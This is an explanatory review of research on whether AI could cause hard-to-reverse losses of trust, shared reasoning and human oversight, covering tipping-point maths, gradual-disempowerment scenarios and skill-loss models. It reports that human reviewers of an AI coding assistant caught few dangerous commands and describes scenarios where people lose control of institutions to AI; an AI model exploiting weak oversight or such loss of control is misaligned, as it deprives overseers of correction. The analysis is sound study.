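# When AI's erosion of trust, shared knowledge and human oversight becomes hard to reverse

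## What makes a loss hard to reverse

Some researchers who study the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) worry less about a sudden disaster than about the gradual weakening of societal capacities. These are abilities that a society relies on and that exist only because many people keep them up. For example, people can act on a news report without investigating it themselves because enough reporters and editors are careful. A profession can correct its own mistakes because enough of its members publish, read and object. The worry is that heavy use of AI could weaken such capacities so much that a society could not restore them, and that no one would notice in time.

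The debate turns mainly on trust, collective reasoning and human oversight.

Trust means relying on sources and institutions that deserve it. Job applications are a small, everyday example of how AI can erode it. On the online labour platform Freelancer, AI tools let applicants write polished, tailored cover letters with little effort, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers could then learn less about applicants from their letters. The stakes are higher in war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, points out that deepfakes (audio, video or text faked or altered with AI) lead people to believe false things, while the mere suspicion of deepfakes leads them to reject genuine material. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* (2026) puts trust in news at 37% of people surveyed, with falls in 29 of 48 markets,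 but these figures do not separate AI from the many other possible causes.

People reason collectively by pooling, disputing and correcting knowledge. A programmer may well get a good answer sooner by asking a chatbot instead of a public forum, but later visitors with the same question will not find the answer on the forum, and nobody else can point out errors in it. Although one such choice does no noticeable harm, millions of them could leave the forum empty.

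Human oversight is people's ability to check and correct what automated systems do. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. It also reports a test with 1,053 paid testers in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

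The damage in each of these cases can be repaired. Employers can hold interviews, programmers can go back to the forum, and a tired reviewer can take a break. Scientists who study lakes, forests and climate have worked for decades on the problem of when such weakening would become a lasting loss, and explaining it here requires a few of their terms.

### A practice that can collapse

A change often sets off other changes that come back to affect the first one. In a reinforcing feedback, the result is more of the same change. In a balancing feedback, the change provokes a response that limits or undoes it. (Ecologists say "positive" and "negative" feedback, which has nothing to do with good and bad.)

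Employers compensated for less informative cover letters by giving more weight to applicants' past work on the platform, which AI cannot easily fake. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. But the study covers six months on one platform, and matching and wages could suffer in a labour market where employers have no such substitute.

Readers' suspicion that books are AI-written may reinforce itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research finding that readers penalise AI-written text when they believe the selection mixes AI and human writing. On Amazon, they can suspect any book, including one written by a person. If authors who write unaided then earn less, some will stop doing so, the share of AI text will grow, and suspicion will grow with it. The research supports the claims about readers, but the rest is conjecture.

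A small equation shows what a reinforcing feedback can do. Let x be the share of people in some profession who keep up a practice, such as reading a document closely before signing it. At x = 1 everyone does it and at x = 0 nobody does. Suppose that the share changes over time as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a)

The left side is the rate at which the share grows, or shrinks if the number is negative. The right side describes people who copy one another. The product x(1 − x) reflects how often someone who keeps up the practice meets someone who has dropped it, and it is zero when everyone or no one keeps it up. The factor (x − a) is the advantage of keeping the practice up, which is positive only while more than a share a of the profession does so. It creates the reinforcing feedback, because the advantage grows as more people keep the practice up. When most colleagues read closely, managers allow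 time for it and people notice who skips it, but when hardly anyone does, reading closely only makes a person slower.

If a = 0.4 and a round of staff cuts lowers x to 0.45, the speed is 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.05, or about +0.012, so the share eventually rises back to 1. If the cuts lower x to 0.35 instead, the speed is 0.35 × 0.65 × (−0.05), or about −0.011, and the share falls towards zero. The value a is a tipping point, a level of pressure or damage beyond which reinforcing feedback carries a system to a different lasting state. The system is also bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions. With a at 0.4, a profession can settle at full practice or at none, depending on its history.

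Now suppose that an AI summarising tool makes skipping easier, so that careful reading is worthwhile only if more people do it, and a rises to 0.5. While x is 1, the factor (1 − x) is zero, so the speed is zero whatever the value of a, and a survey of the profession would show full compliance both before and after the tool arrived. Then the same staff cuts lower x to 0.45. The speed is now 0.45 × 0.55 × (−0.05), or about −0.012, and the practice collapses, whereas before the tool arrived it would have recovered. The tool had narrowed the margin of safety from 60 percentage points to 50 without changing x. The only sign would have been a slower recovery from small dips, known as critical slowing down, which some researchers hope to use as a warning.

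Putting a back to 0.4 may not help. If the share has meanwhile slid to 0.2, a must fall below 0.2 before the practice begins to recover. If a few enthusiasts always keep x at 0.02 or more and a few shirkers always hold it to 0.98 or less, the practice survives a slow rise in a until a passes 0.98, and then it collapses. It recovers only once a falls below 0.02. This is called hysteresis, which means that reversing a shift requires pushing its cause back well past the point where the shift began. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) gives a natural example. Forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back to forest only when it rises to about 2,000.

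If x reaches exactly zero, no value of a revives the practice, because x multiplies everything else in the equation and nobody is left to copy. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) notes that a species that has vanished from a lake or a reef likewise cannot return unless new individuals come from outside. Even reintroducing the practice may not work. With a at 0.4, if a programme retrained 30% of the profession, its graduates would give up the practice one after another.

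The staff cuts are one route past a tipping point, and ecologists know several others. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a single large shock, which pushes a system out of its old state, from a slow change in conditions, which continues until the old state no longer exists. (In the equation, that happens when a passes 1.) The paper also describes systems that would withstand a slow change but shift if the same change came fast. The equation is too simple to represent this possibility, which matters for AI because AI spreads so quickly.

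Hastings and colleagues point out that a system may move slowly near a tipping point, so quick action can still rescue one that has already started towards the other state. In the equation, for example, when a is 0.4, the share takes about twice as long to fall from 0.35 to 0.30 as from 0.25 to 0.20. Reversing the decline at 0.35 requires winning back a little over 5% of the profession, compared with more than 20% at 0.20.

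The equation by itself proves very little about any real profession, because the values 0.4 and 0.5 are invented. The mathematician Soulé proved in 2003 that, for a broad class of models, two stable states require a reinforcing feedback (a vicious circle), but Paige and colleagues stress that such a feedback is not sufficient. If a is set to −0.1, for example, the feedback is still there, because the practice is still more worthwhile the more people follow it. But it is now worthwhile even for someone who follows it alone, so any surviving remnant grows back to full strength. Anyone who claims that a tipping point exists therefore has to show that the practice stops being worthwhile when the share of people following it falls below some level.

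Directly proving that a system has two stable states is even harder. In the cleanest test, researchers would hold all conditions fixed, start the system at different levels and see whether it settles into different lasting states. Ecologists can rarely do this with a lake or a forest, and they still argue over whether their best-studied cases, shallow lakes, coral reefs and savannas, have two stable states. Researchers would find it even harder to run such a test on a profession or a country.

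### Abrupt losses and permanent losses

Whether a loss is abrupt and whether it is reversible are separate questions, though discussions of tipping points tend to conflate them. Climate scientists distinguish the two. In the *Annex VII Glossary* of its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, calls a change abrupt if it is substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. In the report's main text, it calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that timescale. The IPCC rates parts of the climate system on both counts, and all four combinations occur, as they do in societies.

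| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | Climate: Arctic winter sea ice. Society: the American bank run of 1933 | Climate: carbon in frozen ground (for centuries). Society: a fire destroys the only copy of an archive |
| **Gradual** | Climate: Arctic summer sea ice. Society: a team skims its reports a little more each month, until a manager restores the time to read them | Climate: the Greenland ice sheet (for millennia). Society: the last experts in a craft die without successors |

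The bank run of 1933 shows how fast trust can return. After weeks of withdrawals, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States on March 6. When banks began to reopen on March 13, depositors lined up to put their cash back, and within two weeks they had returned more than half of what they had hoarded. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) credits an emergency law that in effect guaranteed deposits in the reopened banks. Depositors had lost confidence, but the banks, the cash and a government able to give a credible guarantee remained.

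The experts are the opposite case. A country might have forty people who can do some job without software. One retires each year, and nobody trains a successor because the software does the job well. For 39 years, any expert still working could teach the skill to a class of students. In the fortieth year that possibility ends, but the number of experts falls by one, just as it did every other year.

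A loss can be permanent without a tipping point, so a search for tipping points would miss some permanent losses. Abrupt changes can also be reversible. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes systems with a single stable state in which a small increase in pressure can cause a large change, but which recover when the pressure eases. How quickly a measure of trust falls is therefore weak evidence of whether the loss is permanent.

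### Why a loss stays lost

A loss can be irreversible for different reasons. The plainest is that nothing is left to rebuild from, because nobody follows the practice any more, the last expert has died, or the only archive has burned. Remnants therefore matter a great deal. Paige and colleagues note that an ecosystem's recovery may depend on seed banks, the dormant seeds that lie in the soil after the plants have gone. Similarly, a few people who still practise a skill could help rebuild a profession. Good manuals and recordings could also help, though less reliably.

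More often, people could undo the loss in principle, but doing so would take more money, effort or time than anyone able to act would accept. The loss is then practically irreversible. Hysteresis is one reason recovery takes so much, because reversing the original cause is not enough. Damage can also destroy the feedbacks that held the good state in place, so restorers have to rebuild those as well. Paige and colleagues conclude that preventing a shift is generally far cheaper than recovering from one, though they add that the threshold remains difficult to identify beforehand. In a hospital, the equivalent would be training new specialists for years under senior staff who are themselves out of practice, while patients wait longer for their results.

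Even when recovery is feasible, it may not happen because the people responsible have lost the power or the wish to order it. A firm that brings back careful human checks on its own takes on delays that its rivals avoid. A ministry may have signed away access to the records its staff would need to make decisions again. People who have never known a practice may not miss it, and citizens who distrust every institution are unlikely to support a repair led by one. Some writers fear that human influence across the economy, culture and government could shrink in this way as AI takes over more of the work, a scenario they call gradual disempowerment.

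The reason a loss is hard to reverse can change over time. For example, an agency could cheaply restore a skill this year but puts it off because the software works well. Ten years later, most of the people who could teach the skill have retired, and restoring it would take a large budget. After twenty years, there may be nobody left to hire who can teach it.

Calling a loss "irreversible" is too vague without at least a time span. The IPCC rates a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation as reversible within centuries and the loss of carbon from frozen ground as irreversible for centuries, but for someone planning the next fifty years, the two ratings mean much the same thing. A time span is enough for ice and oceans because they recover through natural processes. A societal capacity recovers only if people work to restore it, so a claim about it also has to specify who would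 do that work and the limit on the resources they could use.

Suppose a country's hospitals stop teaching doctors to read scans without AI. Perhaps no single hospital could restore the skill within five years on its ordinary budget, but the national health service might be able to do so in fifteen years if it paid for a training programme and protected the teachers' time. People who disagree about whether the loss is irreversible could then both be right, because one may be talking about a single hospital and the other about the health service.

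## Scenario arguments for self-reinforcing decline

Much of the worry that AI could push a society past a tipping point is based on scenarios, which are reasoned stories about how one development might lead to another. The best-known scenarios start from different causes but end with people unable to undo what has happened.

### Many moderate harms and a trigger

An existential catastrophe is one that kills all humans or leaves humanity in a decline from which it can never recover. People who study how AI could cause one have usually imagined a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many AI-related harms, each of them survivable, interact and gradually weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have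 survived causes an irreversible collapse.

The imaginary profession that stopped reading closely after the staff cuts also fell into a self-reinforcing decline. Kasirzadeh applies this idea to the world's economic, political and military systems together, and adds that trouble in one can spread to the others.

Her example is the "Perfect Storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks to attack infrastructure. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread from dictatorships to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before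 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

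Kasirzadeh supports some links in this chain with research and assumes others.

| Link | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes and propaganda ruin public debate | Deepfakes are already convincing, and no method detects all of them | Debate nearly stops, where it might only get worse |
| Surveillance silences people | Studies find that people censor themselves when they believe someone is watching; Greek and Polish authorities have used spyware on opponents | Courts and voters fail to rein it in |
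| Automation destabilises the economy | Economists have studied how AI could displace workers and widen inequality | New jobs never appear in large numbers, and governments fail to fund a basic income |
| A cyberattack blacks out three continents | Local failures have spread through power grids before | Attackers succeed on all three at once |
| Distrust prevents a joint response | Little beyond the story itself | Nearly the whole link |
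| The collapse is permanent | A comparison with COVID-19 | Nearly the whole link |

The claims about failed recovery matter most, because without them the scenario describes a severe but temporary crisis. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and she points to how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast but weak evidence that it lasts, since trade and travel recovered within a few years. Interconnection can also aid recovery, because a country with electricity can send engineers and spare transformers to a country without it.

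Kasirzadeh considers locating the threshold beyond the scope of her paper. She allows for temporary recoveries along the way, and she lists as an open question how to recognise when balancing feedback is about to fail.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any attack or blackout, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

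Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers with jobs, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a company needs staff. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has a reason to keep it fed and able to work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence people have because they are needed is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

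If AI became a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, employers who kept their staff would lose business to those who replaced them with AI. As wages shrank, the state would come to rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI would also provide more of what people read and watch, and more of their companionship, so culture would depend less on people. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as products that keep people awake at night, companies could use AI to pursue the reward more effectively.

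The losses in the economy, the state and culture speed one another up. A company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and if it obtains favourable laws, it grows richer still. A state that uses AI to influence culture makes it harder for citizens to organise against the state or the companies. Kulveit and colleagues also use this argument to address whether people would notice the decline and stop it. Voters might turn to the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would meanwhile be gaining influence over it.

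Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible". They mean that people could no longer command meaningful resources or affect outcomes, and therefore could not restore their own position even if they all wanted to. Their main reason is that people would have lost the power to order a repair. The necessary skills and records might all survive, and the repair might even require few resources, but the decision would no longer belong to people. There would still be people left to rebuild unless the decline went so far that they could not secure the resources they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as global and permanent, so more time for recovery would not help.

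The weakest step in the argument is the one from needing people less to serving them less. Governments funded by oil are a rough test, because they need little tax from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently outlast one of the needs that helped to create them. However, the Norwegian state still depended on its people in most other ways, because oil money did not replace its teachers, soldiers and civil servants as AI would in the scenario.

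### Lost skill as a reason to delegate more

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which people lose the ability to govern as well as the power to do so. It assumes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. Information systems designed to hold attention push visible crises to the top of the agenda. Officials have to react quickly, so human deliberation starts to seem too slow, and they delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, they become worse at judging or challenging the AI's recommendations, which gives them a reason to delegate still more.

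The loss of human oversight could reinforce itself in a budget office, for example. Analysts who have not built a forecast themselves for ten years can hardly reject the AI's forecast, even if they have the legal right to.

Sahoo puts the loop into an equation. Let C be an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions and D the share of decisions it delegates. In a year when the capacity goes unused, it changes to

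C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

and in other years the 0.09 drops out. D rises as C falls, which makes the feedback reinforcing. An institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its capacity each year. Sahoo reports that institutions cross an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with the slowest decay rates tried and 8 to 12 years with the fastest.

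These dates are not forecasts. As printed, the equation has no term that lets capacity grow. Even if an office took back every decision and practised daily, its capacity would never rise. Sahoo therefore assumes the irreversibility that the model was supposed to demonstrate. Sahoo also describes the system as bistable, with a high starting capacity protecting an institution from decline, but under this equation any delegation shrinks capacity, however high it starts.

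The date also depends on where the modeller puts the threshold. At a loss of 17% a year, an institution falls to a fifth of its original capacity after about nine years and to a twentieth after about sixteen.

The decay rates have shaky support. For the 9% figure, Sahoo cites, among other works, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), which concerns memory over seconds and disputes that it fades with time alone. Sahoo also tests the idea on American federal budgets and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the total that year was about $2.7 trillion. AI did not drive those budgets, so at most they suggest that money diverted in a crisis may not come back.

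Sahoo gives a different reason why a loss might last. Rebuilding human expertise would mean paying for years of training in a job that AI already does well, so an institution might refuse even if its leaders had the power and the wish to do it. The loss could then be irreversible in practice without anyone taking over the state.

### Backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that all the feedbacks in their scenarios reinforce the decline, and that there are no balancing ones, such as strikes, new political parties or election wins for candidates who promise to reverse course.

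Such passivity is hard to believe, given how workers have reacted to new technology in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because the workers under threat now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also cites psychological research on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened.

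People act on what they expect AI to do as well as on what it does. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction of disempowerment could instead turn out false because enough people believed it and acted to prevent that outcome. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI.

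He also doubts that a loss would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, which relies largely on voluntary measures. China's government tightly controls both AI and public debate about it. If these differences last, a practice that dies out in one country may survive in another, which could supply the teachers to revive it.

This is a serious objection, because balancing feedback can remove a tipping point altogether. In the equation for the close-reading profession, x was the share of people who keep up the practice and a was the tipping point. Suppose that unions, regulators and angry customers now win back people who have dropped the practice, at a rate r. The equation becomes

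dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a) + r(1 − x)

The right side equals (1 − x)(x² − ax + r). If r is greater than a²/4, the second factor is positive for every x, and the practice recovers from any starting point. With a at 0.4, r has to exceed 0.04, so a response of 0.05 removes the tipping point. But if an AI tool raises a to 0.5, r has to exceed 0.0625, so the same response is too weak. Once fewer than about 36% of the profession keep up the practice, it settles at about 14%. The numbers are again invented, but the example shows that a scenario can be right about the reinforcing feedback, or a critic right about the backlash, and still be wrong about whether the practice recovers.

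Jedlička slightly overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh mentions balancing feedback and writes that a society's capacity to correct itself diminishes as harms accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. But neither work establishes how strong the resistance would have to be, so most of the objection is still valid.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people's power to resist depends on their being needed. The screenwriters had leverage because studios could not get good scripts without them. If AI wrote equally good scripts, a strike would cost the studios very little. Much of the historical evidence for successful resistance comes from times when employers and rulers depended on the people resisting, and in the scenario, that dependence ends. This reply is strong for strikes but weaker for votes, lawsuits and boycotts, and it does not apply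 to the years before AI has replaced most workers. Some countries have also reversed a decline in democracy after it was well under way.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers achieved little that lasted, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may entrench the existing order for decades or even permanently. He accepts that early choices about a technology can bind later generations, as Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge did. He also warns against survivorship bias, or judging the odds only by the survivors. Societies have escaped their technological traps so far, but they may not escape one involving AI that is cleverer than they are. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, on Sahoo's account, much of the expertise needed for a repair might be gone.

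### AI as a normal technology

Other sceptics accept that AI will change a great deal but expect the change to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping their control. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products, their early adoption, and the adaptation of people and organisations to them. He stresses the large gap between what AI models can do and what products built on them are useful for. If each stage takes time, institutions have a chance to adjust. For instance, the preprint server arXiv and the computer science conference STOC have already changed their rules in response to AI.

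Narayanan and Kapoor write that their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and they consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also think she relies too heavily on cyberattackers and similar villains, when the ordinary pursuit of profit is worrying enough. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh about much of the decline but not about how it ends. For readers worried about a profession or a court system rather than the end of civilisation, the agreement matters more.

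*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues against the claims that AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. If these arguments are right, institutions have less time to adapt than they had with electricity.

But even a slow change can end badly. The country in the earlier example lost its forty experts at a rate of one a year. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that when machines took over physical work, people moved on to mental work, and that it is unclear what they would move on to if machines took over that as well. If this took decades, it would be less of a shock, but the outcome would be the same.

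Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts a sudden takeover because AI is unreliable, but he also sees a danger in that unreliability. People can get dependable results from an unreliable system by arranging its surroundings to suit it. For example, the taxi company Waymo first ran its cars in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads, a grid layout and predictable sunshine. Skorburg expects employers to rebuild human work around AI in a similar way, and this worries him more than a machine rebellion. If a hospital did so and later wanted to go back, it would have to retrain its doctors and restore the rotas, forms and training posts that once gave them practice.

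### What a scenario can establish

A good scenario shows that something could happen and how. Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable case that people could lose control of their institutions without a rogue AI, a coup or any single decision that looked like a mistake at the time. A government that watched only for rogue AI would miss this kind of loss of control.

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, because each additional event the scenario requires makes it less probable. If a collapse required six independent developments, each with a 70% chance, all six would occur only about 12% of the time. Real developments are not independent (mass unemployment makes unrest more likely, for example), and other combinations of events might lead to a similar collapse. The true probability could therefore be higher or lower, and none of these scenarios includes the data needed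 to calculate it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, calls the problem potentially very important but reports disagreement about how serious it is.

Several authors describe similar scenarios, but the similarity adds little support for the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford to survive. Its flowchart follows an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it clarifies the argument but is not independent evidence for it.

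The threshold is just as uncertain. Kasirzadeh does not address it, Kulveit and colleagues call for research into how far disempowerment has gone, and Sahoo derives dates from assumed rates of decay. To locate a threshold, researchers would need to know how fast people lose a skill once they delegate the work, how fast they regain it when they take the work back, and how much more they delegate as the skill fades.

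## Mathematical models of skill loss and dependence on AI

In 2026 several research groups published models that link these rates. In Sahoo's equation a lost capacity could never return, but in the newer models people who take work back from AI regain skill by practising. Researchers can therefore calculate whether a loss would last, at least for the simplified people they model.

### Why people might not go back

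Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a large group of people who do the same kind of work, such as translating or programming. Each person either works unaided or uses AI. A person who works unaided earns H, their unaided skill on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who uses AI earns

b − cD

where b is the benefit of AI-assisted work, D is the share of people who use AI, and c is a crowding cost. People who use the same AI tools tend to produce similar work, which loses value as more of it appears. An editor may pay well for one polished AI-assisted story but not for the tenth with much the same plot. In the main example, c is 0.25.

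The skill of people who work unaided rises towards 1, and the skill of AI users falls towards 0 at the same rate. From time to time, each person compares earnings with a randomly chosen colleague and is more likely to copy the colleague's way of working if it pays better. A few people also switch at random.

The simplest version of the model gives everyone the same average skill, which settles at 1 − D. If 30% of people use AI, for example, average skill settles at 0.7. The advantage of using AI is then

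b − 0.25D − (1 − D) = b − 1 + 0.75D

and it grows as more people use AI. The loss of skill is a reinforcing feedback and crowding is a balancing one, but here crowding is too weak to cancel the loss of skill.

Suppose that b is 0.6. When nobody uses AI, the advantage of using it is −0.4, so people who try it tend to give it up. When everyone uses AI, the advantage is +0.35, so people who give it up tend to return to it. Two groups with the same tool can therefore settle into opposite habits. The AI users earn 0.35 each, while the unaided experts earn 1. The AI users would all be better off if they returned to unaided work together, but anyone who does so alone starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing.

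Such a pair of stable states exists, for some values of b, only if

1 − η − c > 8m

where η is the skill that people keep even if they always use AI, and m is the rate of random switching. Random switching pulls the group towards an even split, so the reinforcing feedback has to be strong enough to overcome it. In the example η is 0 and m is 0.002, so the left side is 0.75 and the right side only 0.016. If AI users kept about three-quarters of their skill, the second stable state would disappear.

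If AI improves slowly, almost everyone goes on working unaided until b, the benefit of AI, reaches about 0.925. Only about 5% of people use AI at that point, but use then jumps to more than 99%. If b later falls, people keep using AI until b drops to about 0.325, an effect called hysteresis. If b only ever rises, it never returns to 0.325, so the shift to AI is effectively permanent.

The benefit could fall, for instance if providers raised their prices or courts made users liable for AI's mistakes. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a closely related model and finds that even a temporary rise in the benefit, such as one caused by a period of low prices, can leave people relying on AI after prices return to normal. A company could exploit this by selling AI below cost until its customers had lost the skills they would need to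 work without it.

Lambiotte also shows that skill loss affects the jump back to expert work but not the jump to AI. Without crowding or random switching, a group of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work has a higher payoff than expert work, however quickly unused skill fades. Skill loss can then prevent the group from returning, because a person who gives up AI starts with hardly any skill and regains it slowly. For expert work to spread again, each such person must win over more than one other, on average, before going back to AI. In one example, this happens only if b falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting doesn't affect it.

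### When some people keep their skill

Assuming that everyone has average skill exaggerates the trap. If 90% of translators use AI, the other 10% may still be nearly as good as ever because they practise every day, and their results make unaided work look attractive.

Frigerio and colleagues therefore also track each person's skill separately. The outcome depends on ρ, the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. If people switch every few days, everyone ends up with middling skill and ρ is close to 0. If they keep to one way of working for months, unaided workers become much more skilled than AI users. The reinforcing feedback from skill loss is then divided by 1 + ρ.

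With ρ at about 1, AI use jumps up when b reaches about 0.96 and drops back when b falls to about 0.79. The gap between these values shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17, so AI would have to lose only a little of its benefit before people went back. Simulations of 4,000 people match the calculation.

Researchers could measure ρ, which equals 0.69 times the period over which people typically keep to their choice, divided by the time an unused skill takes to fall by half. For a skill that halves in three months, ρ is about 1 if people keep to their choice for a little over four months. If they keep to it for a year, ρ is about 2.8 and the trap disappears. Whether a tipping point exists could therefore depend on how often people change their working habits.

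The drawback of keeping to one's choice is that it can divide a profession into experts and people who cannot work without AI. If 40% of a profession use AI and its average skill is 0.6, nearly everyone could be mediocre, or most people could be excellent and the rest helpless. The divided profession is less equal, but it still has people who could teach. Lambiotte likewise finds that two groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on who holds the skill.

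More varied AI output makes the trap worse, although sameness is a common complaint about AI. When Frigerio and colleagues reduce the crowding cost from 0.25 to 0.10, the upward jump barely moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the fall back moves from 0.79 to 0.65. Crowding hardly matters while few people use AI. Once nearly everyone does, the sameness of their work is one of the few remaining reasons to work unaided, and more varied AI weakens it. Frigerio and colleagues do not recommend making AI less varied, since variety may be valuable in other ways. But a society could not rely on better AI products alone to make its dependence easier to reverse.

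### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask how capable AI can become before people lose the ability to do without it. In their model, H is a population's unaided capability and D is the share of tasks it delegates:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the top equation, learning raises capability and forgetting lowers it. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so learning shrinks as 1 − D shrinks. They also learn faster when they already know something, and the 0.01 lets a population with no capability start learning again. Forgetting increases as people delegate more.

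In the bottom equation, K is AI's capability relative to a human expert's. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and the last term adds the social pressure to delegate when others do. The parameters α, β, γ and δ set the speed of each process.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at many values of K. Below K = 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They conclude that K has a critical threshold near 0.85, beyond which a small improvement in AI causes human capability to collapse.

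The tipping point at 0.85 comes from the simulated population's starting point as well as the AI's capability, K. For any K below 1, the equations allow a population to settle at full capability with no delegation or at no capability with full delegation, depending on where it starts. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so an AI with K = 0.85 is better than they are from the beginning. At the paper's baseline rates, the equations then lead to full delegation. A population that starts at 0.95 and delegates 2% keeps its capability with the same AI. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random shocks in the simulation, but the starting point is enough to cause it.

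The main test of the model against real data uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With each country's internet use in place of D, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. This is weak evidence for a threshold. Internet use is a poor stand-in for delegation to AI, and nearly all the students took the tests before ChatGPT came out. More importantly, the fit uses only the equation for H. When D comes from outside data, that equation has just one stable level of capability, so even a perfect fit could not show that a tipping point exists.

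Park and colleagues also argue that their model is simpler than its rivals because it has three parameters and the others have 16 or 30. But the equation also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries, because nothing else in it could explain why Indonesia scored far below Finland in 2003. Counting those starting scores would eliminate the model's advantage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show that technology caused scores to fall.

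### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They start from the speed at which a population with no capability begins to learn, which is 0.01α. At that speed, recovery would take roughly 100/α units of time, or 2,000 at the baseline α of 0.05.

But learning speeds up as capability returns. If people stop delegating, D is 0 and the equation becomes

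dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

Solving it for the time from zero to one half gives

t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

or about 92 units. That is less than a twentieth of the 2,000 that Park and colleagues suggest, and another part of their own paper gives a recovery time of about 78. For comparison, a population that delegates everything loses half its capability in about 23 units. Recovery is slower than loss, but nowhere near as slow as centuries for a decade.

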